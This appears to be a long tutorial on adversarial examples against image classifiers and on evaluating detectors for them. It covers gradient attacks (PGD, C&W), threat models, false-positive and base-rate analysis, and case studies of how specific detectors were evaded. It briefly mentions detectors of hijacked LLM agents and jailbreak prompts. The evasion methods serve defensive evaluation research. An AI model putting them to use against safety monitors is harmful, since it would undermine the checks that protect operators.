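# Detectors of adversarial inputs to neural networks, and why hidden gradients make them hard to evaluate

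## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and the place of a detector

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. An adversarial detector is a check attached to the network that rejects such inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described adversarial examples in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they could make a copy that looked almost the same but that the network mislabelled.

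A detector decides whether to accept an input without changing the network's answer. This avoids having to make the network itself robust, but detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published schemes and evaded all of them with attacks written for each one. Judging a detector therefore largely means judging the attacks it was tested against, and most of those attacks follow gradients.

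### Classifiers, losses and distances

A classifier takes an input $x$, here an image written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a label $C(x)$. A neural network computes the label in layers. The last layer gives each class $i$ a raw score called the logit, $Z(x)_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

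A loss $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the network's output for the input $x$ fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to $y$. The gradient of the loss is its rate of change with respect to each of the numbers it depends on, such as the weights or the pixels. In training, engineers take the gradient with respect to the weights and adjust them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss increases.

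An untargeted attack looks for a nearby $x'$ with any wrong label, so that $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack looks for one with a particular wrong label $t$, so that $C(x') = t$, which is harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that papers proposing attacks therefore tend to run targeted ones, while papers proposing defences tend to run untargeted ones, since these choices give each the stronger result.

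Calling an input "nearby" requires a measure of distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$, so an attacker with an L-infinity limit may alter every pixel a little. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance that a claim allows the attacker. Both distances are stand-ins for what a person would notice, and they may be unsuitable outside images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) note in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that the real constraint in malware detection is that the altered program must still do its harm.

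### A linear classifier on 784 pixels

Take a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. It computes one score, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and outputs "3" if the score is positive and "7" if negative. Suppose that every weight in $w$ is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that some image of a 3 has a score of 0.5. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1.

The most damaging choice is to lower every pixel with a positive weight and raise every pixel with a negative one, by the full 0.1 each (assuming that no pixel leaves the range from 0 to 1). Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Together, the 784 changes lower it by 0.784, to −0.284, and the label flips to 7. The L-infinity distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

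Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.028. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. About half the digits were still classified correctly after random noise made them hardly readable, but none were after far smaller adversarial changes.

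Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can move a linear model's score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels. They tested this on a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the error rate rose to 99%.

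They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their parts behave almost linearly. Tanay and Griffin dispute this in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) summarise their objection in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*: the score and the change in the score both grow with the number of pixels, so dimension alone cannot be the explanation. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that an image and its adversarial copy lie on different linear pieces of a deep network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from images to their adversarial copies and found that the target class's logit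 changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. These measurements may well be compatible, since a function can have many small bends and still run close to a straight line. A gradient attack can work in either case, because it needs only a local slope that leads towards an adversarial input.

### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear argument to develop the fast gradient sign method, an attack that can be applied to any network. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single large step can fail to produce an adversarial example.

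Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks at the slope again after each. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and, for an L-infinity budget, repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's slope. Proj, the projection in the method's name, clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to unit length, and projects by shrinking the whole change to length ε if it is longer. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker may restart from another random point and keep the best result.

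In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01 and ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used steps of 2 and ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. One of their CIFAR-10 networks became less accurate as the attack took more steps, with 56.1% accuracy against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

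They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss. This evidence comes from networks whose gradients were informative. Under gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not help to find them, a failed PGD run does not support the same conclusion.

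### The Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and makes the error as bad as it can. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, usually called the C&W attack, fixes the error and makes the change as small as it can. For a target class $t$, its L2 version minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big).$$

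The left-hand term is the squared distance from the original image. The function ℓ measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. If the true class has the highest logit, 9, and the target has 4, ℓ is 5. With κ = 0, ℓ reaches its minimum once the target's logit equals the highest of the others. After that, only the distance term affects the search, moving the image back towards the original. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds the highest of the others by κ.

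The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the search stays close to the original image and the label never changes. A value that is too large leads to the target class but changes the image more than necessary. The attacker therefore runs the whole descent for one value of $c$, raises $c$ after a failure or lowers it after a success, and repeats this to approach the smallest value that works. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this binary search with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each. To keep pixel values in the valid range from 0 to 1, they searched over a new variable $w$, with $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$. Finally, they rounded each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can hold. The changes were so small that rounding sometimes undid the attack, in which case a short further search restored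 it.

The attack depends on using logits instead of probabilities. A confident network's probabilities hardly change near an ordinary image. For a loss based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suits both.

On the linear classifier above, PGD with ε = 0.1 continues after the label flips until it has used the whole budget, ending at a score of −0.284. The C&W attack with κ = 0 stops at a score just below zero, after changing each pixel by about 0.064, at an L2 distance of about 1.8. PGD thus tends to produce high-confidence errors, while the C&W attack produces low-confidence errors close to the decision boundary. A detector that flags unusually high or low confidence may catch one kind and miss the other.

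### Where the detector sits

In a system with a detector, the classifier still labels the input, and the detector accepts or rejects that same input. If the detector rejects it, the system withholds the label, raises an alarm or calls in a person. The attacker now needs an $x'$ within the budget that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

Metzen and colleagues built a detector as a small second network. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, froze its weights, made an adversarial copy of every training image, and attached the detector as a branch to one of the classifier's inner layers. The detector learned to output the probability that an input was adversarial. The system in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) instead runs the same classifier twice, once on the image and once on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or some blurring, and rejects the image if the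 two outputs differ by more than a threshold. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier itself one extra class, reserved for adversarial inputs. All three methods will also reject some ordinary inputs, and the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) require evaluators to measure this effect.

### Why researchers turned to detection

Until 2016 most defences tried to make the network label adversarial examples correctly, and they kept failing. The most promising was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks then succeeded on every image they tried. Metzen and colleagues cited the lack of any known defence against such attacks as one reason to work on detection. Grosse and colleagues hoped, on theoretical grounds, that a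 statistical test could detect adversarial examples, because a network does well on data like its training data and inputs that make it fail must therefore differ statistically from that data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, had already reported one such difference, an abnormal emphasis on image components that account for little of the variation in ordinary pictures.

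Detection is also useful in itself. Xu and colleagues gave the examples of a drone that returns to base when it detects a manipulated input and an online service that excludes clients who send such inputs. They noted that an attacker often needs many attempts, so an operator who notices the failed ones can act before one succeeds.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defence had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly and that researchers had turned to rejecting them instead. Mądry and colleagues soon had partial success with adversarial training, which in their case meant training networks on PGD examples. Their networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks, though they called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Adversarial training has remained in use, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*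 (2025) credits it with improving robustness against various attacks.

### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attack targets the classifier alone, as if there were no detector. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. Xu and colleagues reported detection rates against oblivious attacks of 98% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They left robustness to adaptive attacks for further study. Carlini and Wagner thought any detector should trivially pass a test against oblivious attacks, but six of the ten detectors they tested did significantly worse on it than people had believed.

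An attacker with white-box access has the architecture and weights of both the classifier and the detector, and can compute gradients through them. With query access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be labels or probabilities. Metzen and colleagues observed that white-box access to a detector is a stronger assumption than white-box access to a classifier, because a system must show users the classifier's labels but can often hide the detector's output.

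An attacker can be adaptive without white-box access. An attacker who knows how the defender built the detector can train a similar one, attack that copy, and send the results to the real system. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues made examples against one small MNIST network and fed them to another with half as many units in each hidden layer. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, though it made no errors on images with stronger random noise.

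## Stating what the detector is supposed to achieve

The claim "Our detector catches 95% of adversarial examples" can't be tested without knowing how far the attacker may change an input, what the attacker knows, and how many ordinary inputs the detector also rejects. Taken literally, the claim is false, because an attacker with no limits could replace the whole image. If the authors had a limit in mind but never stated it, they can dismiss any successful attack as outside it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore treats the threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as part of the defence.

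*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim for a classifier: 90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. A claim about a detector also needs a threshold, a false-positive rate and a rule for counting rejections.

### The attacker's goal and budget

An attacker may want to cause any wrong label or one particular error. A malware filter's operator, for instance, may care only about harmful programs that pass as harmless. Other attackers may want to disrupt a service by making the detector reject legitimate inputs, and authors should state whether their claim covers such attacks.

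The budget ε must be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, discusses an MNIST detector tested with L2 changes of up to 8.9, much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With that budget, an attacker can often replace a 3 with a genuine 7, which a detector should not reject.

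An adversarial example outside the stated budget may show that the detector is of little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

### What the attacker knows

Athalye and colleagues observed that researchers use terms such as "white-box" and "black-box" for slightly different settings. They listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

- the architecture and weights of the model
- the training algorithm and training data
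- the random choices made at test time, or only their distribution
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can query the system, and what output comes back

Authors who propose a detector should answer these questions for both networks, and also say whether the attacker knows the threshold and sees the detector's decisions. Athalye and colleagues thought any convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

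This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a cipher key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* requires that the defender can easily replace the secret and that the attacker cannot extract it through queries. A fixed random vector added to a network's output fails the second requirement, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Fresh random choices for every input are acceptable if the attacker knows their distribution.

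A claim about a randomised detector must also define what counts as a successful attack over repeated runs. Athalye and colleagues reported results for two randomised classifiers under a strict rule, which counted an attack only if the classifier erred on all ten runs. That rule suits an attacker with a single attempt, but an attacker who can resubmit the same image needs only one run in which the detector accepts it.

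Some authors claim robustness only to oblivious attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini co-wrote, finds no justification for studying this setting. It adds that Carlini and Wagner regret not making clear that they used such attacks only to expose very weak detectors.

### Limits on computing time and queries

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attacker by its knowledge, constraints and computational effort. Reporting the effort behind an attack helps others repeat it, but a limit on effort is a poor basis for a claim of robustness. Athalye and colleagues gave the example of two defences that are equally robust even though an attacker needs one second to defeat the first and ten seconds to defeat the second.

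An attacker with white-box access searches on private machines, where the defender cannot interfere, so a faster computer or a better algorithm can defeat an unchanged detector. Cryptographers also rely on limits to computing power, but they choose keys so long that the best known attacks would need far more computing power than anyone has. A limit of a few thousand attack steps does not provide that margin.

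Queries are different because each one passes through the operator's system, where the operator can count it, charge for it or block it. A query limit is therefore a fair condition if the weights are secret, the operator enforces the limit, and the attacker cannot get around it by opening more accounts. The claim must still cover attacks prepared on a substitute model, which need no queries until the final attempt.

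### When an attack succeeds

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label if the detector accepts $x$, and $\bot$ if it rejects $x$. An attack on an image with correct label $y$ succeeds if it finds an $x'$ within the budget that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels, so that $f(x')$ is neither $\bot$ nor $y$.

One could simply count the images on which no attack succeeds, but a detector that rejected everything would then get a perfect score. Tramèr rules this out by requiring the system to accept and correctly label the unaltered image as well. Robust accuracy with rejection is then

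$$A_\varepsilon = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ f(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon\big],$$

where $d$ is the chosen distance. Suppose that, out of 100 unaltered images, the classifier mislabels 4 and the detector rejects 1 of the others. If an attack succeeds on 15 of the remaining 95, the measured robust accuracy is 80%. The true value may be lower, since a better attack might succeed on more images.

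The detection rate can be high even when robust accuracy is low. Suppose an attacker makes ten adversarial versions of every image and the detector rejects nine of each ten. The detection rate is 90%, but robust accuracy is zero, because the detector accepts one adversarial version of every image.

Many papers report only error rates, from which Tramèr derived a rough lower bound on robust accuracy. An image can fail in three ways: the classifier mislabels the original, the detector rejects the original, or the detector misses an adversarial version. Robust accuracy is therefore at least 100% minus the sum of these three rates. For a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, the classification error was 5%, the false-positive rate was up to 20% and the miss rate was up to 19%, so the bound is 56%. Robust accuracy could be higher, because some images fail in more than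 one way. However, the bound holds only if 19% is the miss rate against the strongest possible attack, which Tramèr thought highly unlikely.

### Whether rejecting a harmless change is an error

This definition never penalizes the detector for rejecting an altered image, even if the change is tiny and the classifier would have labelled the image correctly. *GAT* (2019) and *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) use the same convention. It makes sense if only attackers alter inputs, since the system doesn't need to give them an answer. But cameras and file compression also alter images slightly, and rejecting those images can cause problems. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to step in.

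CCAT rejects inputs on which the network has low confidence. In a test on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected at least one version altered by no more than 0.02.

Chen and colleagues proposed a measure that covers both conventions, using a fraction α between 0 and 1. For changes up to αε, the system must give the correct label, so a rejection counts as an error. For larger changes, up to ε, it may reject instead. Setting α = 0 gives the definition above, while α = 1 treats every rejection as an error. For CCAT, a change of 0.02 corresponds to α = 0.05, so raising α from 0 to 0.05 lowers its robust accuracy from 75.50% to at most 0.70%.

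They recommend plotting the result for every α. An operator who knows the loss from a rejection can then turn the curve into a single number. If that loss falls linearly from 1 for an unaltered input to 0 for a change of size ε, the total expected loss is the average height of the error curve.

### Detection rates, false positives and the threshold

Most detectors compute a score and reject inputs whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Accuracy alone does not show this trade-off. On a test set that is half adversarial, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false positives has an accuracy of 60%. A detector that catches every attack but rejects 80% of ordinary inputs has the same accuracy.

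A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, often written AUROC or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The area under the ROC curve can mislead because it includes thresholds that no operator would use. For example, one detector might catch 80% of attacks with no false positives, after which its curve rises in a straight line to 100% detection at 100% false positives. Another detector's curve might rise in a straight line from zero to 100% detection at 20% false positives and stay there. Both have an area of 0.9, but at a 1% false-positive rate the first catches about 80% of attacks and the second catches 5%.

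In 2017, Carlini and Wagner advised authors to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve. When they tried two detectors designed for MNIST on CIFAR-10, a 70% detection rate came with a 40% false-positive rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) suggests computing the area under the curve only up to the highest false-positive rate an operator could handle.

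Authors also need to fix the threshold before they see the test data. Arp and colleagues warn that thresholds tuned on test data produce results that may not carry over to real use. Even a properly chosen threshold can miss its target. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector with a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks caught only 68.2% on the test data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), on detectors of prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards, recommends treating the data used to set thresholds as part of the detector's security configuration. It also recommends reporting the false-positive rate reached on realistic traffic and a separate detection rate for each family of attacks.

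### When attacks are rare

Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of those. The detector raises 95 true alarms, but it also rejects 1% of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, the detection rate is $D$ and the false-positive rate is $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

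$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

This share is called precision. The table applies the formula to the same million inputs.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms (rounded) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

When attacks are rare, reducing a detector's false positives does much more to make its alarms reliable than catching more attacks. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a site with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if the software detected every intrusion, its false-positive rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms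 to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% were real, and he expected staff to start ignoring the alarms.

A detector can have a high area under the ROC curve and still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* describes a detector with an area of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

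How much this matters depends on what follows an alarm. Asking 9,999 people to retake a photograph may be acceptable, but sending 9,999 cases to an analyst probably is not. Attackers can also change how often they attack, so a precision figure should come with the assumed attack rate.

### A vague claim rewritten

The claim that a detector "catches 95% of adversarial examples" could become the following, with invented figures:

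> On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the system's robust accuracy with rejection is at least 70% for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Rejecting an altered image does not count as an error. We set the threshold on separate images to give a 1% false-positive rate, and measured the same rate on the test images. The attacker wants any wrong label, has white-box access to the classifier and the detector, and knows the threshold. Neither network uses randomness at test time. We do not limit the attacker's computing time.

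This claim allows at most 3,000 failures. If the classifier mislabels 500 unaltered images and the detector rejects another 100, a critic can refute the claim by submitting successful adversarial examples for 2,401 of the remaining 9,400.

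## Choosing what the detector looks at

A detector can work only if adversarial examples differ from ordinary inputs in a way it can measure. Designers have looked for that difference in the pixels, in the values of the network's inner layers, in an input's distance from the training images, and in how much the output varies when parts of the network switch off at random. Each choice rests on an assumption about what adversarial examples have in common.

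Carlini and Wagner tested many of these assumptions in a 2017 survey of ten detectors from seven papers. They made adversarial examples with an oblivious C&W attack and checked how many each detector rejected. Several of the original papers had relied on weaker attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA). JSMA changes one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel whose change most favours the target class over the others.

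Almost all the results below date from 2016 to 2020 and come from experiments on small images and small networks. They show how these designs fail, but not how well current detectors perform.

### Networks trained to recognise adversarial examples

The most direct design leaves it to a second network to find the difference. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a classifier, made an adversarial copy of every training image, and then trained a separate network to tell the originals from the copies by their pixels. A network of this kind outputs a probability $p$ that the input is adversarial. With $t = 1$ for an adversarial copy and $t = 0$ for an original, training usually minimises the cross-entropy

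$$-t \log p - (1-t)\log(1-p).$$

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, their detector separated the two kinds of image with over 99% accuracy.

To train their classifier with an extra class, Grosse and colleagues first made adversarial examples on an ordinary network. They gave all of these the extra label and trained a new network on batches that were two thirds ordinary and one third adversarial. On MNIST, they tested it with examples made on a network that lacked the extra class. The new network rejected every fast gradient sign example at ε = 0.275 and 97% of the JSMA examples. It rejected only about 0.5% of ordinary images, and its accuracy on them fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The method helped an Android malware detector much less. Retraining on JSMA examples did not stop that attack, although the attacker had to change up to 5.8 features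 of a program instead of 2.3.

Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to an inner layer, which has some appeal because a change too small to see in the pixels must have a large effect by the time the network outputs a label. They tried several positions in a 32-layer network and chose an early one for most attacks, but a deeper one for DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary.

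When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector, it caught 99% of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples. Against the C&W attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. They found the training difficult and very sensitive to its settings, so someone else might have trained a somewhat better detector. Of the two designs that look at pixels, the extra class caught 98.5% of new C&W examples on MNIST and the separate network caught 98%, after both had been trained on such examples. Both did badly on CIFAR-10.

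Later work kept the basic idea. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) describes a system that puts a detector on every inner layer and combines their outputs. Its average accuracy over four attacks was 92.74% on one data set and 90.53% on another, though accuracy alone does not show how many ordinary inputs it rejected. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector trained on simulated particle collisions and then run on real ones recorded in 2012. At strict thresholds, it accepted only around 80% of the real collisions, although nobody had tampered with them.

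A trained detector may also learn a feature specific to the attack in its training set. The table shows the results when researchers changed the attack or its size.

| Detector | Attack in training | Attack in test | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.03 | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.1 | 100% |
| | | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.03 | 99.97% |
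| | | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Grosse and colleagues, MNIST | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.275 | JSMA | 9.63% |
| | JSMA | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.275 | 96.6% |
| | JSMA | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.1 | 77.16% |

The detector that Gong and colleagues trained missed almost every change a third as large as those in its training set. A plausible reason is that the fast gradient sign method moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, which leaves a regular pattern whose strength depends on ε. Their detector also failed on JSMA when trained on the fast gradient sign method, and vice versa, whereas the extra class trained on JSMA also worked on the fast gradient sign method. Metzen and colleagues reported that their detectors generalised to similar and weaker attacks. The three designs differ in too many ways to say why their results differ.

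Gong and colleagues trained on both attacks together and got over 99% accuracy on both, but this helps only with attacks the defender already has. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the same objection to the extra class, which needs data about an attack before it can learn to detect it.

### Principal components and the border of MNIST images

A designer can also choose a statistic by hand. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies and orders them from most to least variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported abnormal emphasis on the last components in adversarial images.

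To measure this, they centred the training images around zero and computed their covariance matrix, $C = U\Sigma U^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the components, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance along each. They then "whitened" each image $x$ by computing

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2} U^\top x.$$

Multiplying by $U^\top$ gives the image's coefficient on each component, and $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ divides each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training set. The detector's score is the variance of the last entries of $z$ (entries 700 to 784 on MNIST and 2,500 to 3,072 on CIFAR-10).

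The area under the ROC curve was 1.0 for fast gradient sign examples on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. For an attack that takes many small steps, it was 1.0 on MNIST, about 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, every fast gradient sign image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for ordinary images.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on MNIST and looked for its cause. The makers of MNIST centred small images of digits inside a larger frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last 74 components, which consist mostly of these pixels, together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training set. An attack that can change any pixel will usually change some border pixels.

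Whitening then magnifies the change. If ordinary images had a standard deviation of $10^{-12}$ along some component, whitening would turn a shift of 0.01 into a shift of 10 billion. A rule that rejected any image with grey pixels at its border would probably catch many of the same attacks, and an attacker could evade both the rule and the detector by leaving the border unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between C&W examples and ordinary images. Adversarial examples therefore need not put unusual weight on the last components. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier score of 0.93, since Carlini and Wagner used a different attack and compared the average size of each coefficient instead of the variance of the last ones. The attacks in the earlier experiment may have put unusual weight on the last components because they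 made larger or rougher changes.

In 2016, Xin Li and Fuxin Li proposed applying principal component analysis to the inner layers. Their detector is a chain of simple linear classifiers, one per layer, and accepts an image only if all of them do. On ImageNet, with an early attack by Szegedy and colleagues, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. With C&W examples, Carlini and Wagner measured 62% detection at 37% false positives on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10. False positives accumulate along the chain. If each classifier independently rejected 37% of ordinary images, a chain of five would reject $1 - 0.63^5$, or 90%. The actual chains rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

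### Comparing batches of inputs

Grosse and colleagues also tried a statistical test on whole batches. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, depends on a similarity function $k$ such as $k(x,z) = \exp(-\|x-z\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For $n$ ordinary images $x_i$ and $m$ suspect images $z_j$, one can write its square as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,z_j).$$

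This compares the average similarity within each batch with the average similarity between the two batches. If all three averages are 0.5, the result is 0. If the average between the batches is 0.3 and the other two are still 0.5, the result is 0.4.

To decide whether a discrepancy is too large to be chance, the tester repeatedly mixes the two batches, splits them at random and recomputes the discrepancy. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a discrepancy as large as the original, the tester concludes that the batches come from different distributions.

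On MNIST, 50 fast gradient sign examples were enough for the test to detect the difference in all 200 repetitions. JSMA required 100 examples. For an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image, even 500 were not enough. The test can't identify which images in a batch are adversarial, and it becomes weaker if the attacker mixes in ordinary ones. Grosse and colleagues developed the extra class for this reason.

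A harmless change can also produce a large discrepancy. In their measurements, the discrepancy was 0.105 for unaltered test images, 0.281 for fast gradient sign images with ε = 0.07, and 0.306 for images that had only been mirrored.

Carlini and Wagner found that the test failed on C&W examples, both in batches of 100 from MNIST and with all 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10. They argued that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples, since this was one of the most powerful available. But they tried only one version of the test, and a different similarity function might give a different result.

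Grosse and colleagues supported such tests with the theoretical argument that inputs on which a network fails must differ statistically from its training data, but this does not guarantee that a test can detect the difference. A classifier also mislabels some ordinary images, and an attacker could in principle produce more images like those. The resulting batch would differ from ordinary data mainly in how often the classifier was wrong, which nobody can measure without the correct labels.

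### Density and distance in the inner layers

The later layers of a network respond more to what an image shows than to its exact pixels. Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 to look there for adversarial examples, on the assumption that they lie far from the training images of the class they imitate. Let $h(x)$ be the values of the last hidden layer for an input $x$, let $t$ be the label the network gives it, and let $X_t$ be the training images with that label. The kernel density score is

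$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum, while one at distance $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001. The score is therefore high only if many training images of the predicted class are close to the input. The detector rejects inputs whose score is below a threshold.

This detector caught C&W examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its nearest adversarial example and found that the adversarial one had the higher score 80% of the time. For those pairs, any threshold that rejects the adversarial example also rejects the original image. They suspected that the detector worked on MNIST because it behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images most similar to it. Earlier work had found a closely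 related classifier effective against adversarial examples on MNIST.

Lee and colleagues (2018) used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the shape of each class into account. For each class $c$, the designer computes the average $\mu_c$ of the inner-layer values, together with one covariance matrix $S$ for all classes. The distance to the nearest class is then

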